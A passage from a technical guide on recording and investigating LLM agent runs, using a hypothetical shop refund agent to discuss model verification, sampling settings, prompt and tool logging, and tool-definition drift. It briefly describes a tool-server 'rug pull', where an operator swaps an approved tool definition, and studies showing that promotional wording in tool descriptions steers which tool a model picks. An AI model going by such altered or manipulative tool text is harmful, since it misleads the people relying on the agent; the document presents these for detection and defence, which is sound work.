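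### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

Tests for change cannot detect that a host has served the wrong model from the start. To check whether a host serves the model it advertises, a tester needs to compare it with a trusted version. This can be a copy on the tester's own machine for an open-weight model, or the official API for a closed model sold through a reseller.

Model equality testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin) sends the same prompts to a hosted endpoint and a reference copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of responses could have come from the same source. AgentProv (Wang and colleagues) reports that the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints. A flag shows that the responses differ, but it doesn't prove that the host swapped the model. Honest hosts also change the text when they set their own default temperature, exclude unlikely words, penalise repetition,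 store the weights at lower precision or add a system prompt.

Wang and colleagues found that adding a system message can make model equality testing report a different model even when the weights are the same. They tested five open-weight models, each with system messages of three lengths, and the test was wrong in 10 of 15 trials. For three of the five models, a system message consisting of a single space was enough to cause the error.

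AgentProv avoids much of this by looking at which tools a model chooses. Each of its 20 test tasks offers several tools that would do the job equally well, such as calendar tools with different names, and the tester runs each task 50 times. Models have stable preferences among such tools, so each tool's share of the calls serves as a fingerprint. A permutation test then compares the endpoint's fingerprint with the trusted copy's. AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised a false alarm in only 1 of the 15 trials with added system messages. A full test takes 1,000 requests, costs under a dollar, and works even with APIs that return only the tool call.

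Whether an alarm is false depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone who suspects a host of selling a cheaper model under an expensive name would want a test that ignores a hidden system prompt. But a person investigating the refund agent would want to detect that prompt, because a hidden instruction to keep customers happy could explain the payment. A test that reacts to any change in the text is more useful for that investigation, provided nobody treats its result as proof that the model was swapped.

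A host could also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that needs only the returned text and a local copy of the advertised model. The test uses the local copy to calculate how surprising each response would be if that model had written it. An honest host's choices tend to shift the whole batch of responses together, so the test first finds the single temperature that best accounts for the batch, then counts the responses that are still very surprising. It flags the endpoint if the count is higher than any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce.

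On 26 ordinary endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model secretly answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one setting it almost never caught this. The results also depend heavily on which choices count as legitimate. When the team didn't count repetition penalties as legitimate, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27% in one setting. An endpoint that openly documents adding its own system prompt was flagged in 79% of tests on short responses and 99% on longer ones.

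A model's answers to factual questions can also help identify it. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows, and keeps those that the official model answers the same way each time, even if the answer is wrong. A different model will rarely make the same mistakes. In 30 trials where the model was the same but the role prompt, temperature or added documents varied, this method raised no false alarms, while model equality testing raised 29. Of the 28 reseller endpoints the team checked, 7 gave answers inconsistent with the official model, and 6 of those were offered as Claude models. The team could not determine the cause, so they treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

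All four methods need a trusted copy, which the shop does not have. The refund agent uses a closed model through the provider's own API, and there is no more official version to compare it with. The shop or the software company can only compare the endpoint's current behaviour with its past behaviour, and only if somebody recorded it.

### What fixed test requests add to a log

The software company can collect that record by sending the provider the same test requests on a schedule and storing the dated results beside the agent's ordinary log. The requests should go through the same account and platform as the agent's traffic, because a provider can treat customers differently. They should also use a stored prompt, tool definitions and settings that nobody edits, so that the developer's own updates cannot affect the results. Keeping the raw outputs as well as the verdict would let a later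 investigator apply a better test.

Two kinds of test request would be useful. One is a general probe, such as the single letter "x" with log probabilities, or the near-tied prompts if the API does not return log probabilities. These probes are cheap enough to run every hour and react to very small changes, many of which will not affect refunds. The other kind copies the agent's real task. The software company could write two made-up conversations in which a customer asks for a refund, one for an order delivered 74 days ago and one for an order delivered 10 days ago, and run each 20 times a day.

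The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers shows why both conversations are needed. If the tests contained only refunds that the agent should refuse, a model that had started refusing everyone would get a perfect score. Fixed tests also show changes only in things that somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's tests before a launch in April 2025 generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on deployment measured flattery.

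An entry for the morning of the refund might look like this:

```
test_time_utc        2026-10-14T06:00:04Z
test_set             refund-tests-v3
model_requested      model-a
model_returned       model-a-2026-10-02
general_probe        S=0.04, p=0.61 (against previous day)
refund_10_days       paid 20 of 20
refund_74_days       paid 3 of 20
raw_outputs          stored
```

One day's figures are weak evidence of a change. If the agent paid none of the 74-day refunds on 6 October and 3 of 20 on 7 October, chance alone would produce a gap like that about one time in nine. If it paid 1 of 140 in the week before the new snapshot appeared and 19 of 140 in the week after, chance is not a plausible explanation.

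Hourly tests can date a change to within an hour or so, and daily tests to within a day. Faults that affect only some requests are harder to catch. Even if a fault affected 16% of requests, as at the peak of Anthropic's bugs, three test requests would miss it about 59% of the time and ten would miss it about 17% of the time, assuming it struck at random. In early August, when that bug affected a much smaller share of requests, a modest set of tests would probably have found nothing.

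Test results cannot identify the cause of a change, but together with the returned name they suggest where to look:

| Returned name | Test results | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Shift at the same time | The new snapshot |
| Stays the same | Shift and stay shifted | The provider's changelog, for an update or serving change |
| Stays the same | Shift, then go back | The provider's incident notices, for a fault or a rollback |
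| Stays the same | No shift | The developer's own prompt, tools and scaffold |

The last row is the weakest evidence because the tests may have missed something. If the changelog and incident notices contain nothing, the shop can still ask the provider about a specific date and send it the stored outputs. Lambda and Nebius declined to explain their suspected changes to outside researchers, but a paying customer with a dated record may get further.

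## Which sampling settings should be logged, and can a run be repeated?

The refund agent ran at temperature 0.7 with its reasoning effort unset. To judge whether either setting contributed to the payment, an investigator needs to know how each one affects the output and whether the provider applied the values the scaffold sent.

### Temperature, top-p, seed and limits

The probabilities of the possible next tokens come from scores called logits, and the temperature controls how the provider's system converts one into the other. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, Chauvin and colleagues give the chance of drawing that token as

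$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the refund agent is choosing the word that decides a customer's request, and only three words are plausible: "decline" with a score of 4.0, "escalate" with 2.5 and "refund" with 1.0.

| Temperature | "decline" | "escalate" | "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 0.7 | 88.4% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| 1.0 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
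| 2.0 | 59.0% | 27.9% | 13.2% |

With the same scores, the improper refund happens about once in 80 runs at temperature 0.7 and once in 8 at 2.0. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the system takes the token with the highest score. Log probabilities are defined at temperature 1, so an investigator who has them can calculate the odds between the listed tokens at any other temperature.

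Top-p limits which tokens the system can draw. The system adds up the tokens' probabilities from most to least likely and discards every token after the total reaches the chosen value. AWS's *Request and Response* gives a default of 0.999 for Claude models on Amazon Bedrock. In the example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 would make "refund" impossible, because the other two words total 96.1%. If the log showed that setting, an investigator could rule out an unlucky draw from these scores. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

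A seed is the starting value for the random number generator, so the same seed should give the same draws. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a best effort to return the same response, and warns that changing the model or temperature can alter the response even with the same seed.

The output limit caps the number of tokens in a response, and stop sequences are strings that end the response when the model writes them. Either can cut an answer short, so the log should include the stop reason that the provider returns. The tool choice setting can force the model to call a tool. If the software company's scaffold had forced a call to `issue_refund`, that would explain the payment better than any temperature setting could.

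### Effort in place of temperature

Many of Anthropic's newer models no longer let developers adjust the sampling. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values return an error. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October 2026, can also reject these settings. Older models allow more adjustment. A November 2026 entry about text watermarks in the *Claude Platform release notes* discusses Claude Sonnet 4.6 requests with non-default temperatures, which implies that the model still accepts them. Google still documents both a temperature setting and a seed.

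Anthropic has also withdrawn fixed thinking budgets, which let developers cap the tokens a model spent on reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, launched in April 2026, supports only adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how much to think, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. A request with a fixed budget worked on Opus 4.6 but returns an error on 4.7.

The main remaining control is reasoning effort. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels, from "low" to "max", as a signal to the model rather than a strict budget. Effort affects the whole response, including the number of tool calls. On Haiku 5.5 with long agent prompts, low effort makes the model more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. A refund agent that skips a check might never compare the delivery date with the 30-day rule, so effort could explain the payment better than temperature.

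The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so "medium" does not produce the same amount of thinking as it did on Sonnet 5. The levels also differ between providers. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the documentation for a multi-provider programming library, explains that Google's Gemini has only three levels, so the library's "high", "xhigh" and "max" all have the same effect there. The log should therefore record the effort level alongside the returned model name. It should record both for every call, because a developer can change the effort partway through a conversation.

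### What a blank field meant on the day

A setting left blank takes a default, which can differ between models. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so an agent that switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the effort runs one level lower. Switching from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 raises the effort again. Anthropic warns that these requests still succeed, and the change shows up only in cost, speed and results. A product built around a model can also have its own default, such as the one in Claude Code, which Anthropic has lowered.

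Gateways add another layer of defaults. OpenRouter's *Parameters* explains that the company fills in missing values, such as 1.0 for temperature. OpenRouter ignored one of its own effort parameters, `reasoning.effort`, for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, when it began applying the setting. An agent that had been sending "low" would have started running at low effort that day, although neither its request nor its model name had changed.

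Logs can also record settings that never took effect. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the gateway ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for that model. If a developer sent a temperature of zero to make the agent predictable, the log would show zero even though the agent ran at some other setting.

A log should hold two values for each setting, the one the scaffold sent and the one that applied. If the response does not report the applied value, the developer has to take it from the provider's documentation and note the date. Setting every value explicitly is simpler. On Anthropic's API, sending the default effort level by name gives exactly the same behaviour as leaving the field out, and it keeps the value in the log after the default changes.

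### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, as in the prompts that can reveal a change of model, that difference can decide which one the model outputs.

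Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that the order of the additions varies mainly because batch sizes vary, and not, as many people had assumed, because processors working in parallel finish at unpredictable times. Given the same batch of requests, the calculations that produce a response come out the same each time. But a server groups more customers' requests together when it is busy, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Differences between the provider's machines can add to the variation.

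The lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical.

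This consistency slows the server down. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first consistent version 55 and an improved one 42, 62% slower than the standard. Later that month, LMSYS reported in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that its own serving software slowed by about 34% on average. LMSYS also added a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable at temperatures above zero.

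These methods help only a developer who controls the server. If the software company ran an open-weight model itself, it could turn on deterministic mode and log that setting, the seed, the processor type and the software versions. It would need to log the last two because a different processor or version can still change the result. The refund agent uses a closed model over an API, so the shop has to expect some variation.

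Small differences between runs build up in an agent because each call's output becomes part of the next call's input. If each of 20 calls had a 99% chance of matching the original, the whole run would match only about 82% of the time.

### Playback, re-execution and repeated runs

"Replay" can mean different things. Playback reruns the agent's code with the recorded outputs instead of contacting the model. Re-execution sends the recorded input to a live model with the same configuration. Repeated runs do this many times to estimate how often a result occurs.

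Playback is useful for testing the scaffold. If the software company adds a delivery-date check and plays back the coat conversation, the scaffold will receive the same refund request, and the company can see whether the check blocks it. Playback can't show whether a better system prompt would have stopped the model from making the request.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents an open-source recorder that saves a run as a folder of files and can play it back. It contacted no live model in any of 10 test scenarios. But only 2 of 10 workloads that used tools ran to completion, because the recorder supplied the model's responses but not the tools' results. A second *NovaFabric* report (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, October 2026) describes a newer release that also supplies many tool results, but includes no new tests of how often playback completes.

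By default, the newer release stops playback if the agent makes a call that has no recorded response or leaves a recorded response unused. A tool call with no recorded response runs live only if the operator has allowed that class of action, which prevents playback of the coat conversation from paying the customer a second time. At the lower recording levels, the software stores only hashes of some tool results, and it can't play those results back.

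NovaFabric does not guarantee an exact repeat of a remote model's output. Its "exact" mode reports whether a run meets the conditions for an exact repeat, which are a fixed software environment and a seed on every call, but does not rerun anything. Seyedkazemi Ardebili regards rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment.

Repeating a run on a live model can depend on which account sends the requests. Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in thinking blocks, which the scaffold sends back with each later request in the conversation. These blocks work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. If an outside investigator uses an unlinked account to resend a stored conversation, Anthropic's API removes the blocks and answers anyway, so the model works without its earlier reasoning. The response lists the removed blocks only if the developer has turned on an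 optional feature.

The API also returns an error if someone edits the system prompt or an earlier message and then sends back the thinking blocks that followed it. An investigator comparing two system prompts should therefore rerun the conversation from the start under each one. Dropping the blocks would avoid the error, but it would also change the model's input. Any rerun should replace `issue_refund` with a stand-in so that no money moves.

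### How many reruns are enough

If an error occurs in a fraction $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If the refund agent makes an improper payment in 1% of runs, this gives 298.07, so the software company would need 299 runs.

| How often the error occurs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
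|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Seeing an error once takes far fewer runs than measuring its rate. At a true rate of 1%, 299 runs would produce about three errors on average, but any number up to six would be normal. To estimate the rate to within half a percentage point, the company would need about 1,500 runs. The cost is usually manageable. The logged refund call had 3,127 input tokens, so at Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million, sending it 299 times would cost about $7.50, plus output.

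The formula also works in reverse. If 299 runs produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Twenty clean runs are much weaker evidence, because even with a 13% error rate, 20 runs would produce no errors about 6% of the time.

### When the payment does not happen again

Suppose the software company reruns the coat conversation 20 times with the logged configuration, and the agent refuses the refund every time. The log could still be accurate and unaltered. If the agent makes the logged error in 1% of runs, there is an 82% chance that it won't appear in 20 reruns.

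Failing to reproduce an error is more informative when the error was common. In the week after the new snapshot appeared, the software company's daily tests recorded 19 improper payments in 140 runs. At that rate, 299 reruns of the same test should produce about 40. If they produced none, chance could not explain the gap. Either something had changed since, such as the provider fixing a serving fault, or the log was missing something that mattered, such as a default setting.

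A failed playback is more direct evidence of a gap. If the agent's code makes a call with no match in the recording, the recording is incomplete, the code has changed, or the code depends on something outside the recording, such as the time of day.

A successful rerun shows that the logged configuration can produce the payment, but not that the agent's decision was good. *Replayable Financial Agents*, a study cited by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, found no detectable link across thousands of runs between how consistently an agent decided and how accurate it was.

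NovaFabric can also compare two recorded runs and flag any call whose temperature, seed or top-p changed. It would miss a change in a default value if both logs left that field blank, which is another reason to record the applied value.

### Settings fields for the refund agent

The record for the refund call could include these settings:

```
temperature        sent 0.7     applied 0.7
top_p              sent none    applied 0.999 (default)
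seed               none
reasoning_effort   sent none    applied medium (default)
defaults_source    provider documentation, read 2026-10-14
max_output_tokens  2048
stop_sequences     none
tool_choice        auto
stop_reason        tool_call
api_version        2026-06-01
```

The API version should be logged because updating the provider's client library can change it. Anthropic released a new API version on 21 October 2026, and new releases of its client libraries use it by default.

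The effort line suggests another possible cause of the payment. Suppose the May snapshot defaulted to high effort and the October snapshot defaults to medium. Because the scaffold never set the effort, the alias change on 7 October would have both replaced the model and lowered its effort. To separate these effects, the software company can run the 74-day test on the October snapshot 100 times at medium effort and 100 times at high. If the improper refunds largely disappear at high effort, it can fix the agent by setting that level. If they continue at about the same rate, the lower effort was probably not the cause, and the company should compare the two snapshots at the same effort level.

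## How should system prompts and tool definitions be recorded?

If the effort level does not explain the payment, the software company would next look at the text the model read. It could open the refund agent's system prompt file, but that file is only part of the model's input, which the scaffold rebuilds for every call.

### Layers of text

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* uses a sample session with illustrative token counts to show how much text Claude Code loads before the user types anything.

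| Layer | Tokens | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 | Core instructions |
| Memory | 680 | Notes the agent saved in earlier sessions |
| Environment | 280 | Current folder, operating system and similar details |
| Outside tools | 120 | Names only |
| Skills | 450 | One-line descriptions of packaged instructions for particular tasks |
| User's instruction file | 320 | Preferences for all projects |
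| Project's instruction file | 1,800 | Conventions for this project |

These layers add up to 7,850 tokens, and none of them appears on the user's screen. The user's first request is 45 tokens long.

Claude Code adds more text to the model's context during the session. When the model reads a file, Claude Code adds any project rules for that kind of file, and the user sees a one-line notice but not the rules. Full definitions of outside tools load only when a task needs them, so the definitions the model receives can change between calls. A subagent, which takes over part of the work, gets its own system prompt. After Claude Code condenses a long conversation, it reloads most of the start-up text but not the list of skills.

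Saving the source files would not be enough to reconstruct the model's input. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its memory file, whichever comes first. An investigator with a copy of the whole file might wrongly assume that the model had read line 300.

The refund agent's input has fewer layers. The scaffold adds only today's date and the customer's name to the instructions and the refund policy. Even the date matters, because without it the model would have to guess how long ago the coat arrived.

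### Text the provider adds

When a request includes tools, Anthropic's API inserts a system prompt that enables the model to use them. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the length of this prompt for each model. It is 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it is 286 tokens if the model can decide whether to call a tool and 406 if the developer forces a call. The tool choice setting therefore also changes the model's input.

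The documented length of the inserted text can change while the model's name stays the same. In October 2025 Anthropic listed 346 tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 with the default tool choice, and by November 2026 it listed 313. Either the text got shorter or Anthropic corrected its table. A developer who had logged the input token count of the same request on both dates could tell which.

Anthropic also inserts a system prompt when a developer requires answers in a fixed format, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*. Its client libraries may change the format before sending it. For example, if the refund agent's format capped the amount at $150, the library would remove the cap, because the API doesn't support numerical limits, and mention it in the field's description instead. Some of the libraries' helper functions still check the answer against the original cap, but a log of the developer's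 format would show a strict limit that the model received only as a description.

A developer can sometimes detect added text from the input token count, as with the OpenRouter hosts that had inserted hidden prompts. But small discrepancies are weak evidence. Anthropic's *Token counting* describes its counts as estimates that may include tokens the company adds for "system optimizations". The documentation for OpenClaw, a widely used personal assistant, lists "provider wrappers or safety headers" among the things that fill a model's input and notes that users cannot see them.

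### How much a sentence can change

Hagar used TRACE in October 2026 to measure the effect of a single sentence of user memory. Six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, answered five questions about the US midterm elections. For each question, their search tool always returned the same ten articles. The scaffold inserted either one of nine short memories, as a hidden message just before the question, or no memory. Each combination was run ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs.

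Memories saying that the user liked to read a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three cited sources. The increase was 33 percentage points for left-leaning or centrist publishers and 39 for right-leaning ones. With GPT-6 Luna, the chance for right-leaning publishers rose from 8% to 58%. A control memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

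The effect of a memory also depended on the model. One memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article under any condition. Hagar cautions that real memories build up over many conversations, so the effects in commercial products may be larger or smaller.

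The system prompt and tools were the same in all 3,000 runs. If a log held only those, the question and the answer, an investigator could not explain why one run cited a publisher and the next did not.

The wording of tool definitions matters too. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that small edits to a tool's description could substantially change how often models chose it over similar tools. The edits included adding assertive phrases, usage examples and a claim that the tool was actively maintained.

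*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested how praise with no checkable claim, such as "world-class", affects which tool a model calls. The hypotheses and analysis were fixed before the data was collected. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each had to call one of two tools. Adding four kinds of praise to one tool's description raised its share of the choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Praise also led nano to choose the wrong tool more often. When one tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, nano chose it in 16% of runs without praise and 51% with praise.

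The order of the tools had an even larger effect. When the two descriptions were identical, both models chose the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. In an earlier exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the second. The main study covers only two small models, and Wang calls its results provisional until independent raters have checked the phrases. Still, a log should keep tools in the order the model saw them, because sorting them alphabetically would remove information that might help explain the model's choice.

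### Labels, templates and full requests

The shortest way to record a prompt is a version label. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a log format for agents that investigate computer outages, and its example record identifies the prompt as `rca-prompt-v7.2`. A label makes it easy to compare runs under version 7.2 with runs under the previous version. The label is useless if nobody kept the text of version 7.2, and misleading if somebody edited the text without changing the number. It also covers only the base prompt, not the memory, date or tool definitions.

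A fuller record has the template and the values that the scaffold put into it. Suppose the refund agent's template contains this line:

```
Refuse refunds requested more than {refund_days} days after delivery.
```

The scaffold fills in `refund_days` from the shop's settings. If the settings fail to load, the model may receive a sentence with no number in it. A version label would be the same either way, but a log of the values would show that `refund_days` was empty.

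A template and its values may still not be enough to reproduce the text, because how they are combined depends on the scaffold's code. The code may leave out a section, shorten a long memory or put the layers in a different order. An investigator who rebuilds the prompt with a newer version of the code may get text the model never received.

The third option is to save the request as the scaffold sent it, which is the closest a developer can get to the effective request. TRACE does this for experiments. Before each model call, it saves the complete context the scaffold has assembled, then the exact request sent to the provider. It also saves the system prompt, every tool definition and call, and any changes to files in the agent's workspace. The agent cannot see the logging code.

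A saved request shows that a sentence was in the input but not necessarily how it got there. If the refund agent's input contained "This customer expects quick refunds", the request alone would not show whether the sentence came from the shop's policy or from a memory of an earlier conversation. TRACE therefore records, for each memory, when the scaffold selected it, how the scaffold turned it into text, where it inserted the text and whether anything later changed the memory. TRACE also records which instruction files and other resources each session loaded.

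Commercial products can save full requests too. LangWatch, which makes monitoring software for agents, describes a Claude Code setting called `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` that exports the content of each request and response. Neither this setting nor TRACE can capture what the provider adds after the request is sent, so only the provider could supply that part.

I would not choose among the three.

 The label is convenient for searching, the values show which layer changed, and the saved request settles what the scaffold actually sent.

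### Storing each text once

Saving every request in full can take a lot of storage. Suppose an agent's system prompt and tool definitions come to 60 KB, or about 15,000 tokens at OpenClaw's rule of thumb of four characters per token. A million calls would produce 60 GB of logs from this text alone. Almost all of it would be repetition, because the developer might change the text only 30 times over those calls.

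The scaffold can avoid the repetition in three steps:

1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the text.
2. If the store has no text under that hash, save the text there.
3. Write the hash in the log entry for the call.

The system prompt and the tool definitions should have separate hashes, so that an investigator can see which of them changed. Each hash takes 64 bytes when written as text.

| What the log stores | Calculation | Size |
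|---|---|---|
| Full text with every call | 60 KB × 1,000,000 | 60 GB |
| Each version once | 60 KB × 30 | 1.8 MB |
| Two hashes with every call | 2 × 64 bytes × 1,000,000 | 128 MB |

The versions and hashes together take about 130 MB, roughly 460 times less than the full copies, and an investigator can still read the exact text behind any call.

The saving depends on keeping the parts that vary out of the hashed text. If the scaffold writes the customer's name into the middle of the system prompt, each customer produces a new hash and a new 60 KB entry in the store. The developer should store the fixed template once and log the varying values with each call. At 1 KB per call, these values add 1 GB over a million calls.

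The conversation also repeats, since each request includes everything that came before it. Vispute and Kadam object similarly to systems that save an agent's whole state at every step. In a run of 20 calls that each add 2 KB, the requests contain 420 KB of conversation, only 40 KB of which is new. Storing each message once and recording each call as a list of message hashes removes this repetition too.

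The stored texts must last as long as the log entries that refer to them. If the software company deletes old prompts after 90 days but keeps its logs for a year, some older entries will contain hashes of prompts that have been deleted.

### When a tool server changes its definitions

A developer controls the system prompt, but a tool definition may come from another company. Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The scaffold gets each tool's name, description and input format from the server and adds them to the model's input. The server's operator can change these definitions from one day to the next. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* points out that such changes can cause problems even when the operator means no harm and the server hasn't been hacked. In a rug pull, a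 malicious operator offers a harmless definition until the developer approves it, then replaces it.

Tool definitions change often. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, examined 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and removed another 22.1%. The researchers also tested remotely hosted servers weekly for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. An investigator therefore can't count on getting an old definition from the server, or on the server still being available.

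Liu and colleagues had a language model make realistic changes to 123 servers, then ran agents on both the old and new versions. Task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools caused the drop, while removing redundant ones had almost no effect.

Developers can detect a changed tool definition by pinning it. *MCP Drift Detection*, the documentation for the ai-tool-guard software library, describes how. When the developer deploys the agent, the library puts each tool's schema into a standard form, so that field order doesn't matter, and saves its SHA-256 hash. While the agent runs, the library hashes the live schema the same way and blocks the tool if the hashes differ.

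Suppose the shop's delivery company runs the server that provides the refund agent's `find_order` tool. The company changes the tool's approved description from "Returns an order with its delivery date" to "Returns an order with its latest shipping date". The hashes no longer match, so the log can show that the definition changed and when. The log should keep both texts, because an investigator needs them to judge whether the new wording could have misled the model. The pin should cover the description as well as the input format, because wording strongly affects what models do.

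Vercel's own tool instead saves a static copy of the definitions in the developer's code. The model then keeps receiving the approved text, though the server may no longer behave as that text describes.

Pinning a tool's definition cannot reveal a change in what the tool does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *ProbeID*) repeatedly tested 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven began to give different responses although their pinned versions had not changed. Their method, ProbeID, saves a tool's answers to a set of test inputs when the developer approves the tool, then later sends a secret selection of those inputs and compares the answers. It cannot detect a change that the test inputs don't reach, or a tool that secretly copies data elsewhere while giving the same answers.

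For the refund agent, this kind of change could be as small as `find_order` switching from day-month to month-day dates. The definition's hash would stay the same, but the agent might misread how long ago the coat arrived. The software company could catch this by requesting the same test order every day and saving the answer alongside its daily refund tests.

### Secrets and personal data

Prompts can contain sensitive data, such as a password pasted into the instructions or a customer's address in a memory. The scaffold should remove this data before it writes the log entry. Recording the template and the values separately makes this easier, because most personal data is in the values. The template and the tool definitions can then go into the shared store without exposing customers' data. Anthropic similarly tells developers to keep patient information out of output formats, because it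 caches those formats without the protections it gives to prompts and answers.

When something is removed from a log, the log should also show the removal. In Claude Code's monitoring data, according to the monitoring company Fiddler, the prompt field contains the word "REDACTED" unless the operator has turned on prompt logging, and a separate field holds the prompt's length. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says that the Cowork agent's outside skills and plugins appear under a placeholder name unless the operator chooses to capture tool details. An investigator could learn that an outside skill ran, but not which one. Anthropic also truncates tool input strings longer than 512 characters in its monitoring data.

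A blank `refund_days` shows why these cases need different marks. The value could be blank because the scaffold sent nothing, because someone removed it from the log, or because the log never recorded it. Only the first would help explain the payment. Each field could have one of five states:

- **recorded**, with the full value
- **empty**, if the scaffold sent a blank
- **withheld**, with the reason and the length of the original
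- **truncated**, with the original length
- **not captured**, if the logging system never had the value

The record should not include an ordinary hash of a withheld value, since anyone could recover a phone number, for example, by hashing every possible number and comparing the results. An investigator who reruns the conversation should replace each withheld value with one of the same kind. Replacing a customer's name with another name is unlikely to affect a refund decision, but replacing a whole memory could, as Hagar's results suggest.

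### Prompt and tool fields for the refund agent

The record for the refund call could include these fields, with the hashes shortened here:

```
prompt_label       refund-prompt-v41
template           sha256:9b3e...c204 (text stored)
var.today          2026-10-14
var.refund_days    [empty]
var.customer_name  [withheld: personal data, 11 characters]
memory             none loaded
tools              sha256:e07a...51fd (text stored)
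tool_order         find_order, issue_refund
find_order_pin     matches definition approved 2026-09-02
request_body       stored, 1 value withheld
provider_added     [not captured] tool prompt, 286 tokens documented
```

The empty `refund_days` is a strong lead. Suppose the stored templates show that on 12 October someone at the software company replaced the number 30 with a variable so that each shop could set its own limit. Two days later the shop's settings failed to load, so the model received a refund rule with no number. The company can rerun the coat conversation 100 times with the blank and 100 times with the 30 restored, using the same snapshot and effort level.

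The missing number cannot explain everything, because improper payments also rose in the company's daily tests after the new snapshot appeared on 7 October, and those tests use a stored prompt that still contains the 30. The new snapshot may have made the agent more likely to pay late claims in general, and the missing number may have made this payment more likely still. Also running the old snapshot with and without the number would show how much each change contributed.

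## What identifies the scaffold that ran?

The scaffold should have fetched the missing `refund_days` number from the shop's settings. To find out why it didn't, the software company has to know which scaffold ran on 14 October and under what conditions. It would need to know this even if nothing had visibly failed, because a model can behave differently in different scaffolds.

### The same model in different scaffolds

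*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, done partly to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. In one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results using the paper's code. CORE-Agent, a scaffold written for that benchmark, beat a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI models in another.

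A much larger difference appeared in December 2025, after the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran CORE-Bench Hard with Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent. The leaderboard team checked the results and published them on its *CORE-Bench Hard* page.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
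| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |

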